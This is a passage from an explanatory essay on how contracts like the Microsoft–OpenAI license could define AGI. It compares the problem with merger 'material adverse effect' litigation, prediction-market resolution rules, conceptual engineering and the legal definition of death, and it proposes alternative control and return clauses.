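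Reuters points to industries that have moved away from such questions. Some early catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters, had unclear triggers, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds often depend on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a specified place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often promise further payments if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date. The parties don't have to agree on what makes a drug safe and effective because the FDA decides that anyway, but no agency certifies AGI.

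### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have tried to avoid defining AGI. Polymarket's contract, reproduced by Struct, pays out if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by the end of 2026. A similar market listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* also depends on an announcement by OpenAI, with a deadline at the end of 2029. Both contracts would pay out even if the announcement were false.

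These rules shift the dispute from whether AGI has been reached to whether it has been announced. Brockman is an official representative by any standard, but traders could still disagree about whether his remarks at the Astra launch counted as an announcement. Those who had bet on one could quote "I think we're there", and those who had bet against it could point out that he avoided a plain yes when asked about a formal declaration.

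Even a simpler event can divide the people who resolve these contracts. The law firm Steptoe describes two markets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but didn't audibly sing or hold a microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance. Its competitor Kalshi, where people had traded more than $47 million on the question, interpreted its own terms more conservatively.

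It is much easier to check whether OpenAI has announced AGI than whether it has achieved it, and an announcement works reasonably well for settling bets between strangers who can't influence what OpenAI says. It would have been a bad trigger for Microsoft's license, because OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights to new models by issuing a press release.

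## What material adverse effect clauses show about deliberate vagueness

Companies that merge routinely let billions of dollars depend on words that a judge might have to interpret, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and closing, when the buyer pays, and the target company may get into trouble in the meantime. Buyers therefore want a clause that lets them walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) cites a study by lawyers that found such a clause in 97% of agreements for large American acquisitions from 2008.

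Parties could easily define a material adverse effect with a number, such as a 40% fall in annual profits, but they rarely do. The agreement that Laster (2018) interpreted as the judge in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* defined it as something that "has a material adverse effect" on the company's business, results or financial condition. If expert lawyers can safely leave "material" undefined, perhaps they can do the same with "AGI".

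### How Delaware judges gave the phrase content

Many merger agreements send disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery. In the court's leading case on material adverse effect clauses, the chicken company Tyson Foods agreed on January 1, 2001, to buy IBP, the largest American beef distributor, for $30 a share. A cold winter hurt both businesses, and IBP's operating earnings for the first quarter were 64% lower than a year earlier. Tyson tried to withdraw, and IBP sued to make it complete the purchase.

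Leo Strine, the judge in *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, first had to decide how long a decline must last. He reasoned that one bad quarter may matter a great deal to a speculator but much less to a company buying for the long term, as Tyson was. He therefore looked for damage to IBP's earning power over a period "measured in years rather than months". Strine thought the decline would have been material if the first quarter had been typical of what was to come, because IBP would then have earned about $200 million a year, against a five-year average of $386 million. But by May analysts expected earnings of at least $1.50 a share for 2001 and $2.33 for 2002, compared with an average of $1.85 in an earlier trough of the beef cycle. Strine ordered Tyson to go through with the merger, though he was "confessedly torn". He regarded who should bear the uncertainty as a policy question,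 and decided it should be the buyer.

In July 2007 the chemical company Hexion agreed to buy another, Huntsman, for $10.6 billion. Huntsman's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) was 19.9% lower in the first half of 2008 than a year before. But it had fallen by only 3% over the whole of 2007, and for the whole of 2008 Huntsman forecast a fall of 7% and Hexion forecast 11%. Vice Chancellor Lamb held that these declines did not amount to a material adverse effect.

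Lamb's opinion also settled how to measure a decline. The parties disagreed about whether to use EBITDA or earnings per share, and Lamb chose EBITDA because earnings per share depend on how a company finances itself, and a buyer paying cash will replace the target's financing anyway. He compared each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, since Huntsman usually did worse in the second half of the year. He refused to count Huntsman's missed forecasts. The company had cut its 2008 forecast by 32%, but Huntsman had not guaranteed its forecasts in the agreement, and Hexion could have bargained for a guarantee.

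Lamb remarked that no Delaware court had ever found a material adverse effect in a merger and that this was no coincidence. Over the next decade, many deal lawyers came to believe that no court ever would (Slack and Glasser, 2018, *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*).

The exception came in October 2018. The German company Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018) puts the deal at $4.75 billion. Akorn's results collapsed almost immediately. The table compares each period with the same period a year earlier. A fall of more than 100% means a profit turned into a loss.

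| Period | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| Third quarter 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| Fourth quarter 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| First quarter 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

Laster gave as much weight to the causes as to the figures. New competitors had entered the market for Akorn's three top products, and it had lost an important contract. Akorn's chief executive had no reason to think the competitors would leave. Analysts had cut their forecasts of Akorn's EBITDA for 2018 to 2020 by more than 60%, compared with 11% to 15% for similar companies. Akorn argued that Fresenius could still make money on the purchase, but Laster replied that the clause concerned the value of Akorn's business on its own. Fresenius also won on other grounds, including serious problems with the data behind Akorn's drug applications.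 Skadden's *Analyzing Akorn* (2018) describes the opinion as the court's first finding of a material adverse effect after a trial. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result that December.

None of the judges set a percentage threshold. Laster cited a treatise according to which most courts had found a material adverse effect when profits fell by 40% or more, but he added that a smaller fall might be enough and a larger one might not. IBP's 64% fall had not been enough because its cause was temporary. After 2018, lawyers could use the three cases to tell a buyer with some confidence that one terrible quarter would not release it from the deal, and that a year of losses with a lasting cause probably would. The outcome of a 30% fall over eighteen months was still hard to predict.

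### Exceptions for known risks

Drafters who leave "material" undefined usually add a long and precise list of exceptions. In Akorn's agreement, a downturn in the economy or the whole industry did not count, nor did changes in the law, wars, pandemics or the effects of announcing the merger. Fresenius bore those risks, although Akorn bore some of them if they hurt it disproportionately compared with other companies in its industry. Otherwise, Akorn mainly bore the ordinary risk of running its own business, which it was best able to control.

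IBP's agreement had no such list, and Strine refused to infer an exception for industry-wide problems. Exceptions became more common afterwards. Akorn's agreement had them, and Akorn blamed "industry headwinds" for its losses. Laster found that the causes were specific to Akorn's products and that, even if they were industry-wide, they had hurt Akorn far more than its competitors.

The list of exceptions can matter more than the general phrase. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), a buyer of American luxury hotels tried to withdraw after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The exceptions did not include pandemics, but they did include "calamities", and the court held that the pandemic was one. The buyer therefore could not rely on a material adverse effect, but it could withdraw on other grounds, including the seller's breach of a separate promise to keep running the hotels as usual.

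Under Akorn's agreement, a fall in the share price or a missed forecast did not itself count as a material adverse effect, but its cause could. An AGI clause could treat benchmarks the same way. A score of 99% would not by itself make a system AGI, but the parties could still rely on the abilities behind the score. They could also state that an executive's announcement doesn't count, or that a legal ban on unsupervised work doesn't disqualify a system. Each exception would remove one known dispute, even if the parties never agreed on a full definition.

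### Why leave out the number?

The usual explanation for vague terms is that they save effort at the start. Negotiating a precise test for every possible disaster is expensive, and most deals never face one, so the parties accept a higher cost later in the unlikely event of a lawsuit. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, add that parties can make litigation cheaper or more reliable by writing their own procedural rules, such as who has to prove what.

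Choi and Triantis think that saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because a profit threshold takes one line to write. The same agreements contain many numbers elsewhere. When Pfizer agreed to buy the drug company Wyeth for about $68 billion in 2009, Wyeth promised not to spend more than $50 million on any one acquisition before closing, yet the agreement gave no figure for a material adverse effect.

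Their own explanation starts from the errors that numerical thresholds cause. A share price can fall because the whole market did, and quarterly profit can fall because of the weather. Under a clause that released the buyer after a 50% drop in quarterly earnings, Tyson could have abandoned a company that was basically sound. A threshold can also miss a lasting problem that has not yet shown up in the accounts. Because anyone can easily check the number, the parties will enforce it even when it gives the wrong result.

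A vague clause is expensive to enforce, and Choi and Triantis argue that this can be an advantage. In an invented example, a seller would gain $100 million by forcing a reluctant buyer to complete a deal, a lawsuit would cost the seller $40 million, and the court gets such cases right 70% of the time. If the business is sound, the seller can expect 70% of $100 million, less the $40 million, which leaves $30 million, so it sues. If the business has suffered lasting damage, the seller can expect only 30% of $100 million and would lose $10 million on average by suing, so it lets the buyer go.

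The seller knows the state of its business better than any court, and it reveals what it knows by deciding whether to pay for a trial. An unreliable court can therefore produce reliable results, as long as it is right more often than wrong. The trial must also cost the right amount, in this example between $30 million and $70 million. If it costs less, sellers sue even with bad claims, and if it costs more, they give up good ones. The parties can adjust what is at stake by agreeing on a fee for walking away.

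The argument shows that vagueness can be rational, but not that companies choose it for that reason. Akorn sued to enforce its merger even though, in Laster's view, neither it nor its expert really contested that its stand-alone business had collapsed. Fresenius had promised $34 a share for a company that analysts thought was worth $5 to $12 without the deal, and legal fees were small compared with that difference. This is only one case, and any claims deterred by legal costs would never have reached a court.

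Choi and Triantis also discuss other motives for vagueness. A party that proposes a precise test may seem to expect trouble, and bankers whose pay depends on the deal being signed have little reason to raise awkward questions. A vague clause can also be useful in renegotiation. In 2007 the investment firm Lone Star invoked one against the lender Accredited Home Lenders. The two settled on a price of $11.75 a share instead of $15.10, without a court having to decide what the phrase meant.

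### Would the same approach work for AGI?

Like a material adverse effect clause, an AGI clause has high stakes and expert parties, and a judge may have to apply it years later. The objection to simple numbers is even stronger for AGI, because a developer can train a system for a particular test, while Akorn had little power to keep competitors out of its market. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) generally recommends precision for terms central to the deal. But earlier in the tree, he recommends a vague term, possibly with precise illustrations, where a precise one would contain serious errors or let the other side get around it. For AGI, the parties could attach descriptions of hypothetical systems and state which ones qualify.

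The first question in Thomas's tree, however, is whether vagueness would give the drafter a strategic advantage. In 2019 OpenAI could have answered yes and Microsoft no, so the tree might have led OpenAI to draft a vague definition and Microsoft a precise one.

The screening argument applies poorly to AGI clauses. If a declaration of AGI would move $10 billion from one company to another, even a 2% chance of winning is worth $200 million, which would pay for a very long lawsuit. A party would give up a weak claim only if it feared some other loss, such as damage to its reputation. For screening to work, the court's judgment must also match what the parties meant to reward or excuse. OpenAI may know far more than Microsoft about what its system can do, but if the two never settled what AGI was, OpenAI could not determine from any fact about the system whether its claim is good.

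"Material" is also easier to apply than "AGI" because it is mostly a matter of degree. Lawyers who disagree about whether a 30% fall in profit is material will agree that a 60% fall lasting equally long is worse. The parties in the Hexion case argued over which measure to use, but both measures described one company's earnings, and Lamb had a good reason to prefer EBITDA given the buyer's purpose. Rival accounts of AGI, however, measure different things, such as how well a system does paid work and how quickly it learns, and a system can improve greatly on one while barely changing on another.

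A judge could still look to the purpose of an AGI clause, as Strine did with Tyson's clause. If the clause was meant to keep a transformative technology out of an investor's hands, the system's power would matter most. If it was meant to release money when a product succeeded, commercial value would be more relevant. The same system could then be AGI under one contract and not under another, without either judge being wrong.

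A first ruling on an AGI clause could set a useful precedent by establishing who has the burden of proof, whether "most" work means hours or wages, and whether a laboratory result is enough. Later contracts could adopt these answers or avoid them with different terms, as merger lawyers did when they added exceptions after the IBP case. In a working paper quoted in Improbable Research's *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society* (2018), the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Giacomo Ponzetto call vague clauses a public good because disputes over them produce precedents that make later contracts more complete. But few companies would volunteer to pay for the litigation that sets the first precedent.

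Courts may also apply a precedent more broadly than its origin justifies. According to an article on Mondaq, a Delaware judge applied Strine's merger test to a license for packaged Mrs. Fields cookies because the license used "material adverse effect" without defining it. A ruling about OpenAI's license could similarly influence how courts interpret a contract that used "AGI" for a different purpose. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating the clause's purpose and defining the term.

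Courts would also have few AGI cases from which to develop a standard. Almost every large merger has a material adverse effect clause, yet seventeen years passed between the IBP ruling and the first win for a buyer. Only a handful of known contracts have mentioned AGI, and an expert panel's private decision would not bind anyone else. AI also changes faster than courts work, so by the time an appeals court had ruled on Astra, the parties would probably be arguing about a system several generations newer, and perhaps comparing it with people who used Astra in their jobs. The ruling might still establish which measure they should use, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that measure has nothing to do with general intelligence.

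## Conceptual engineering and the legal definition of death

A judge applying an AGI clause has to ask what "AGI" means, or what the parties meant by it, while people drafting a new clause can ask what it should mean, given the clause's purpose. Philosophers call this second task conceptual engineering, which means assessing and redesigning a concept for a purpose. American lawmakers did much the same with the word "death" around 1980, and the results since then are the best available evidence of what redesigning a legal concept can and can't settle.

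### Replacing a concept

The logician Rudolf Carnap called his version of the method explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes it as replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one. The first step is to give examples that pick out the use that matters. Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. The second step is to propose a replacement, which Carnap judged by four criteria:

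- **Exactness.** The new concept should have clear rules of use.
- **Similarity.** It should serve the intended uses of the old one, though it need not cover all the same things.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should be more useful in theory, for example in stating scientific laws.
- **Simplicity.** This counts only once a proposal satisfies the other three.

Carnap's example was the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales. Biologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them because it was more useful, even though it was less similar to the everyday one. Carnap held that no explication is the correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes.

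Brun (2015) confines explication to re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes and treats making them more exact for practical reasons as a different activity. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness concerns how well a concept supports scientific laws, which a license agreement does not need to do. A drafter therefore has to replace it with something like whether the definition serves the clause's purpose, and has to identify that purpose first.

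In *Gender and Race*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) distinguished three ways of asking what something is. We can study our concept of it, investigate what our words in fact pick out in the world, or ask what we want the concept for and whether another would serve us better. Haslanger took the third approach to gender and race because she wanted concepts that would help people fight injustice. On this approach, the world alone can't settle the matter, and "it is up to us to decide". She didn't think this permits every redefinition. She thought it reasonable to keep the old word if its central functions stay the same and the goals and likely effects of the change are acceptable.

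People sometimes redesign concepts without noticing. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) describes an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast and strong the horse was. One side used "athlete" for animals and the other didn't, so each said something true in its own sense of the word. Plunkett and Sundell think the two sides were still disagreeing, about which sense to use in a conversation where calling something an athlete honors it. They call such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation. The same thing can happen when people argue about whether waterboarding is torture, if one follows the United Nations definition and the other follows a much narrower one that the US Justice Department formerly used. More is at stake in that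 argument, because the choice of definition affects what people will permit interrogators to do.

This helps explain why many people in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra kept arguing even after they had said what they meant by "AGI". They may have been negotiating over which meaning should get a word that brings prestige and investment. Critics of Plunkett and Sundell point out that such a negotiation also needs some agreement about what the word is for, and people often disagree about that too. This is a fair objection to treating the whole public debate about AGI as one negotiation, since a company launching a product and a scientist comparing minds use the word for different purposes.

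The word's purpose is easier to identify in a contract, because the clause attaches consequences to it. But the time to negotiate its meaning is before signing. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Plunkett and Sundell have extended their account to legal disputes, such as whether a riding mower is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A judge who treated a contract dispute as a negotiation over meaning, and picked the most useful one, would risk giving the parties a bargain they never made, though the judge has more freedom where the parties left a gap.

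### How death acquired two legal tests

For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which one defined death. The mechanical ventilator could keep a patient's lungs and heart working after the brain had stopped, and doctors disagreed about whether such a patient was dead. The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made the question urgent.

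In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response even to severe pain, no movement, no reflexes and no breathing during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the finding. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

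The committee openly explained why it wanted a new criterion. Patients who would never wake burdened their families and occupied hospital beds, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant. In giving these reasons, the committee was addressing the question Haslanger would ask more than thirty years later. The reasons also invited suspicion, and the philosopher Hans Jonas soon objected that the need for organs was shaping the definition. But this suspicion didn't show that the committee was wrong about the patients.

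The Harvard doctors saw no need for legislation because the law already treated death as a factual matter for physicians, but legislators disagreed. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) lists three competing model laws from the 1970s, from the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) describes how the three organizations and a presidential commission developed a single text in 1980.

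Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead after the irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Whoever determines death must follow "accepted medical standards". Nearly all the states have taken their legal standard for brain death from the Act.

The legislatures that adopted the Act decided that a person whose brain has stopped working is legally dead, even if the heart still beats. A neurologist can establish that the brain has stopped working, but medicine cannot settle whether the law should then treat the person as dead. The legislatures left the choice of examinations to doctors, so hospitals could improve their tests without asking every legislature to amend the law.

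Britain never passed such a statute, and judges have had to work out the law case by case. In *Malcherek and Steel*, decided together in 1981, two men convicted of murder argued that doctors had caused the deaths by switching off the victims' ventilators. The court rejected this, but Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, conceded that modern techniques had led to a "blurring" of traditional concepts of death.

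Most deaths count as deaths under both the old concept and the redesigned one. Thumma and colleagues put determinations based on the brain at under half of one percent of American deaths, and about two percent of those in hospitals. AGI has no similarly large set of ordinary cases in which a machine qualifies under every definition. Computers have separated abilities that usually come together in people, much as the ventilator separated the functioning of the heart from that of the brain, so a model can excel at research mathematics and fail at much of an office worker's job.

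### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

Some people, including many Orthodox Jews, believe that a person whose heart is beating is alive. New Jersey's 1991 statute accommodates them. If a doctor has reason to believe that declaring death based on brain function would violate the patient's religious beliefs, the doctor may use only heart and lung function.

The exemption became famous through the case of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl who bled heavily and went into cardiac arrest after throat surgery in Oakland, California. Doctors declared her brain-dead on December 12, 2013. Her family didn't accept that a girl with warm skin and a beating heart had died. A court-appointed neurologist confirmed the diagnosis, and California issued a death certificate. In January 2014 the family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until June 2018. New Jersey then issued its own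 certificate, so her two official dates of death are four and a half years apart.

The dispute was partly factual. The neurologist Alan Shewmon studied videos of McMath and concluded that she had sometimes responded to requests to move. If he was right, she no longer met even California's definition of death. The family was also suing the hospital, and could claim the cost of future care only if she was alive. In 2017 a California judge declined to treat the 2013 diagnosis as final and left the question for a jury, but she died under New Jersey law before a jury could decide it.

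The other part concerned values. Two people could agree on every detail of McMath's condition and still disagree about whether to call her dead. New Jersey let the family's belief decide, which works because one patient's exemption doesn't change anyone else's status. Parties to a license can't do the same. If OpenAI believes that AGI has arrived and Microsoft doesn't, the license to the new system still has to be either in force or not.

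### The revision that failed

The Act's brain test and its deference to doctors turned out to conflict. The hypothalamus, a part of the brain, helps control how much water the kidneys retain. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that it still works in about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead. These patients don't meet the Act's requirement that all functions of the entire brain have ceased, even though their doctors followed accepted standards. Countries could require tests for the hormones involved, but Scientific American notes that none does.

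The Act's scientific rationale was also in doubt. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the Act's history, the drafters relied on evidence that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so a brain-dead patient's body would soon die too. Doctors have since learned that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis, as McMath's did.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission convened a committee to revise the Act, with more than 100 outside participants. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the questions before it, including whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Doctors commonly call the loss of a function "irreversible" if nobody could restore it, and "permanent" if it will not return because nobody is going to try to restore it. The difference matters for organ donors whose hearts have stopped, since doctors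 often declare death after a few minutes, when resuscitation might still succeed.

One option would have replaced the whole-brain test with three signs that doctors can check at the bedside: permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of the brainstem reflexes. This would have made the law match medical practice. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops objected in a joint submission that this option would replace whole brain death with partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). Patient advocates and medical organizations also disagreed strongly. A survey by the neurologist Ariane Lewis, reported by Medical Xpress (2023), found wide support for revising the Act but deep division over how to revise it.

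The Uniform Law Commission discussed its draft *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023) that summer, but the draft went no further. The committee's leaders suspended the work in the fall. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, an outlet critical of the revision, they hoped that "mid-level principles will become apparent", presumably meaning rules that people could accept despite their deeper disagreement.

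So the old text remains in force, and people keep contesting it on new points. In June 2026, the parents of a two-year-old girl sued to stop a Houston hospital from testing whether she was brain-dead (Ma, 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*). *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) covers new guidelines for retrieving organs while keeping blood flowing through them, and bioethicists' remaining doubts about the practice. The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to cause a donor's death by taking vital organs. If a machine restores circulation in the body of someone declared dead because circulation had stopped, critics can reasonably ask in what sense the stop was irreversible.

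The drafter of an AGI trigger could copy the structure of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, putting the standard in the contract and leaving the test procedures to experts. But AI evaluation has no licensed profession with widely accepted tests, as medicine does, so a clause that relied on "accepted standards of AI evaluation" would leave the test largely undefined. The drafter would have to name a protocol. The contract should also state whether the protocol or the standard prevails if a system passes the protocol but doesn't seem to meet the standard. The Act left that question open, and people still argue about whether patients are dead if they meet the accepted tests for brain death but their hypothalamus still functions.

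### Aguilera Briones's framework

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a way of assessing definitions of AGI for use in public decisions. It assesses how well a definition would let independent, competent people decide whether a system meets it, in a way that interested parties can't easily manipulate. A definition meant for forecasting, or for triggering precautions early, would need other qualities. There are five criteria, each marked high, partial or low:

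1. **Operationalizability.** Someone else must be able to run the test and get the same result.
2. **Generality.** The definition must require success across very different domains, chosen before anyone sees the results, or on kinds of tasks for which the system had no preparation.
3. **Explicitness on autonomy.** It must state whether the system has to act independently. Yes and no are both acceptable answers, but silence earns a low mark.
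4. **Reference standard.** "Better than a human" is too loose without stating which humans, and at what.
5. **Procedural stability.** Results must remain comparable over time, and revisions must not change the outcome of tests already taken.

Aguilera Briones scored one example from each of the five main families of definition. The first example combines common claims that AI outperforms people on some set of tasks.

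| Definition | Testable | General | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

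None of them has high marks throughout. There are no totals because they would hide the reasons for the marks. The charter's row matters most here because the 2019 contract took its wording from the charter, and the row's partial marks reflect gaps that a judge would also face.

A separate audit records who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the definition. The audit produces no score, and an author's financial interest doesn't make a definition false. For the charter, the audit records that the company that wrote the definition has reasons both to announce AGI and to delay announcing it, that nobody has the task of certifying the result, and that the company can revise the definition internally. For the Microsoft agreement, it records that the parties changed the arrangements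 twice in seven years.

The audit is the framework's most useful part for lawyers, since a precise definition protects a party poorly if the other side can amend it or certify its own success. The marks deserve less confidence because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other people would assign the same marks. Aguilera Briones calls the result a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. No institution has used the framework.

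Chollet's definition got a high mark for testability because its benchmark fixes the tasks and the conditions of success. Three months later, Astra's score on a newer version of the benchmark turned out to depend heavily on the software around the model. A second assessor who knew this could defend a lower mark of "partial" by arguing that the definition left an important condition open.

Aguilera Briones also uses the audit to argue for "definitional sovereignty", an institution's capacity to set or contest the definitions it lives under, certify for itself whether something meets them, and revise them under public accountability. Aguilera Briones is concerned about countries that import other people's categories along with their AI. The 19 countries in a Latin American index receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. A government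 there might replace a foreign model fairly easily but still measure its progress against a foreign index of "AI maturity".

Under the proposal, a country can adopt a shared standard instead of inventing its own definitions, as long as it has the expertise to dispute the standard and can refuse later revisions. Moving the decision to a national ministry doesn't help if the ministry answers to nobody. New Jersey's treatment of death is a fair illustration, though the example isn't from the paper. The state adopted the brain test that others were using, but refused to apply it to people whose religion rejects it. It could do this because its legislature had authority over the question, which the legislature of a country bound by a private contract between two American companies lacks.

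### Redrafting the Microsoft trigger

The 2019 agreement excluded AGI from Microsoft's license and defined AGI by comparison with human workers. A conceptual engineer would ask what the clause was for before considering that definition. Two answers are plausible, and they call for different tests for AGI.

The first purpose is control: no investor should own a technology powerful enough to transform the world. A clause for this purpose might read:

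> Microsoft has no license to a Reserved System. A Reserved System is an AI system that, under the protocol in Schedule 1, completes at least half of the listed projects without human help and to a standard that experienced professionals would accept. Copies working together count as one system. This definition applies whether or not OpenAI has released the system or earned anything from it.

The figure of one half is only an illustration, and the definition depends mainly on which projects are listed. The list should contain projects that would give whoever controlled the system unusual power, such as designing a better AI model, running a large company for a year, or taking a new drug from an idea to human trials. Writing good marketing copy would not belong on the list, however much people pay for it.

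The second purpose is return. The investor should earn an agreed amount, after which the benefits should go elsewhere. Here the clause could be much shorter:

> Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue ends on the day its total receipts under this agreement reach $92 billion, as certified by an independent accountant.

The sum is the return that Microsoft was aiming for in early 2023, and the clause contains no reference to intelligence. The reported "sufficient AGI" test of 2023 seems to have mixed the two purposes, because it depended on whether a system could generate a certain profit. Applying it means forecasting profit rather than adding up receipts.

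| | Control clause | Return clause |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Supervised tests | Audited payments |
| Who decides | Technical panel | Accountant |
| A trading program that makes a fortune and can do nothing else | Not triggered | Triggered once Microsoft has received enough |
| A model that can run a laboratory but that OpenAI keeps to itself | Triggered | Not triggered |
| Thousands of modest products that together sell very well | Not triggered | Triggered once Microsoft has received enough |

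The purpose also determines which mistakes to guard against. OpenAI may be unable to take back a dangerously powerful system that it hands over by mistake, but it can compensate Microsoft if it wrongly withholds an ordinary one. The control clause should therefore have a fairly low threshold and let OpenAI withhold a system while the panel tests it. To discourage false alarms, OpenAI should pay for the delay whenever the panel finds that the system was not reserved. This payment requirement would have removed much of the leverage that the original clause gave OpenAI. The return clause needs none of these provisions, since a payment can correct an accounting error.

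Judged by the five criteria, the control clause is testable and clear about autonomy. "Experienced professionals" is a looser standard than it looks, so the protocol would have to specify the number of reviewers and how they vote. The clause is weakest on generality, because a developer could train a model on the listed projects. The panel could keep some projects secret until the test, but both companies would have to trust it. The standard would also be unstable, because projects that looked hard in 2019 would become routine. The parties could allow the panel to replace old projects, but only for systems it hasn't yet tested.

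Conceptual engineering doesn't determine which purpose Microsoft and OpenAI should adopt. Perhaps OpenAI cared about control and Microsoft about the return on its investment. They could then have signed a control clause for the license and a return clause for the payments, and bargained over what to exchange for each. That is easier than negotiating over the nature of general intelligence. The dates the companies adopted in April 2026 limit what Microsoft gets, much as the return clause would.

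### Objections

The philosopher Peter Strawson complained that to offer an explication of a concept is "to change the subject" and doesn't solve the philosophical problem. Someone who wonders whether Astra is generally intelligent doesn't find out by hearing that it completed half the projects in Schedule 1. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when stated clearly, but clearer language is not enough to resolve disputes about death. McMath's family was not confused by imprecise language, and a statute that permitted the hospital to disconnect the ventilator did not answer their question.

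The objection is much weaker for contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know who could use which system, and a redesigned clause specifies that. Haslanger's condition about central functions is a sensible guide to whether they should keep the word "AGI". The control clause preserves one of the word's functions, which was to mark off a technology too important for an investor to own. Because the return clause preserves none of them, calling its condition "AGI" would mislead the public about what had happened.

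Another objection is that the method brings in values of its own. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can define intelligence without taking sides on values or interests, but someone with interests also had to choose the five criteria the paper proposes. Aguilera Briones takes this objection seriously and replies that the framework doesn't declare any system to be AGI, so its author gains nothing from a particular verdict, and that the standard it applies is openness to challenge, not freedom from value judgments. If value judgments ruled out a method, they would also rule out every public standard.

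The last point is persuasive, but the first is weaker than it looks. Giving low marks to definitions based on chosen tasks makes it harder for companies to announce AGI, even if the framework includes no verdict of its own. Aguilera Briones does disclose a further stake, since the conclusion that states should build the capacity to contest definitions supports the author's wider research program. Readers can take that stake into account and change the criteria, whereas most people can't change a definition in a private contract.

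The most serious difficulty may be that companies are in the best position to engineer concepts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accuse AI developers of defining intelligence on their own terms and favoring definitions that suit benchmarks or help sell products. Conceptual engineering invites people to choose meanings for their purposes, so it could make this practice respectable. The audit would at least expose the practice, but it wouldn't give anyone else a say in the definition. A company can protect itself by refusing to sign a contract, but the public has no such option, even when the clause is supposed to protect the public, as OpenAI's was.

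Including more people makes it harder to agree on a definition. The committee that tried to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act heard from more than 100 participants with very different philosophies and couldn't find a text that the states would widely adopt. Two companies can agree on a definition in a few months partly because they leave out most of the people affected. That is acceptable for a payment clause, but a control clause meant to serve humanity ought to have a panel that neither company can dismiss. OpenAI should also publish the protocol, except for the secret projects.

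Finally, ordinary meaning can still affect how a court reads a definition that was supposed to replace it, as it did in the Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014). After learning that her husband had made her friend pregnant, Carol Anne Bond spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under a statute that implements an international treaty. The statute defines a chemical weapon to include any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless it is meant for a peaceful purpose. On its face, this definition covered Bond's chemicals.

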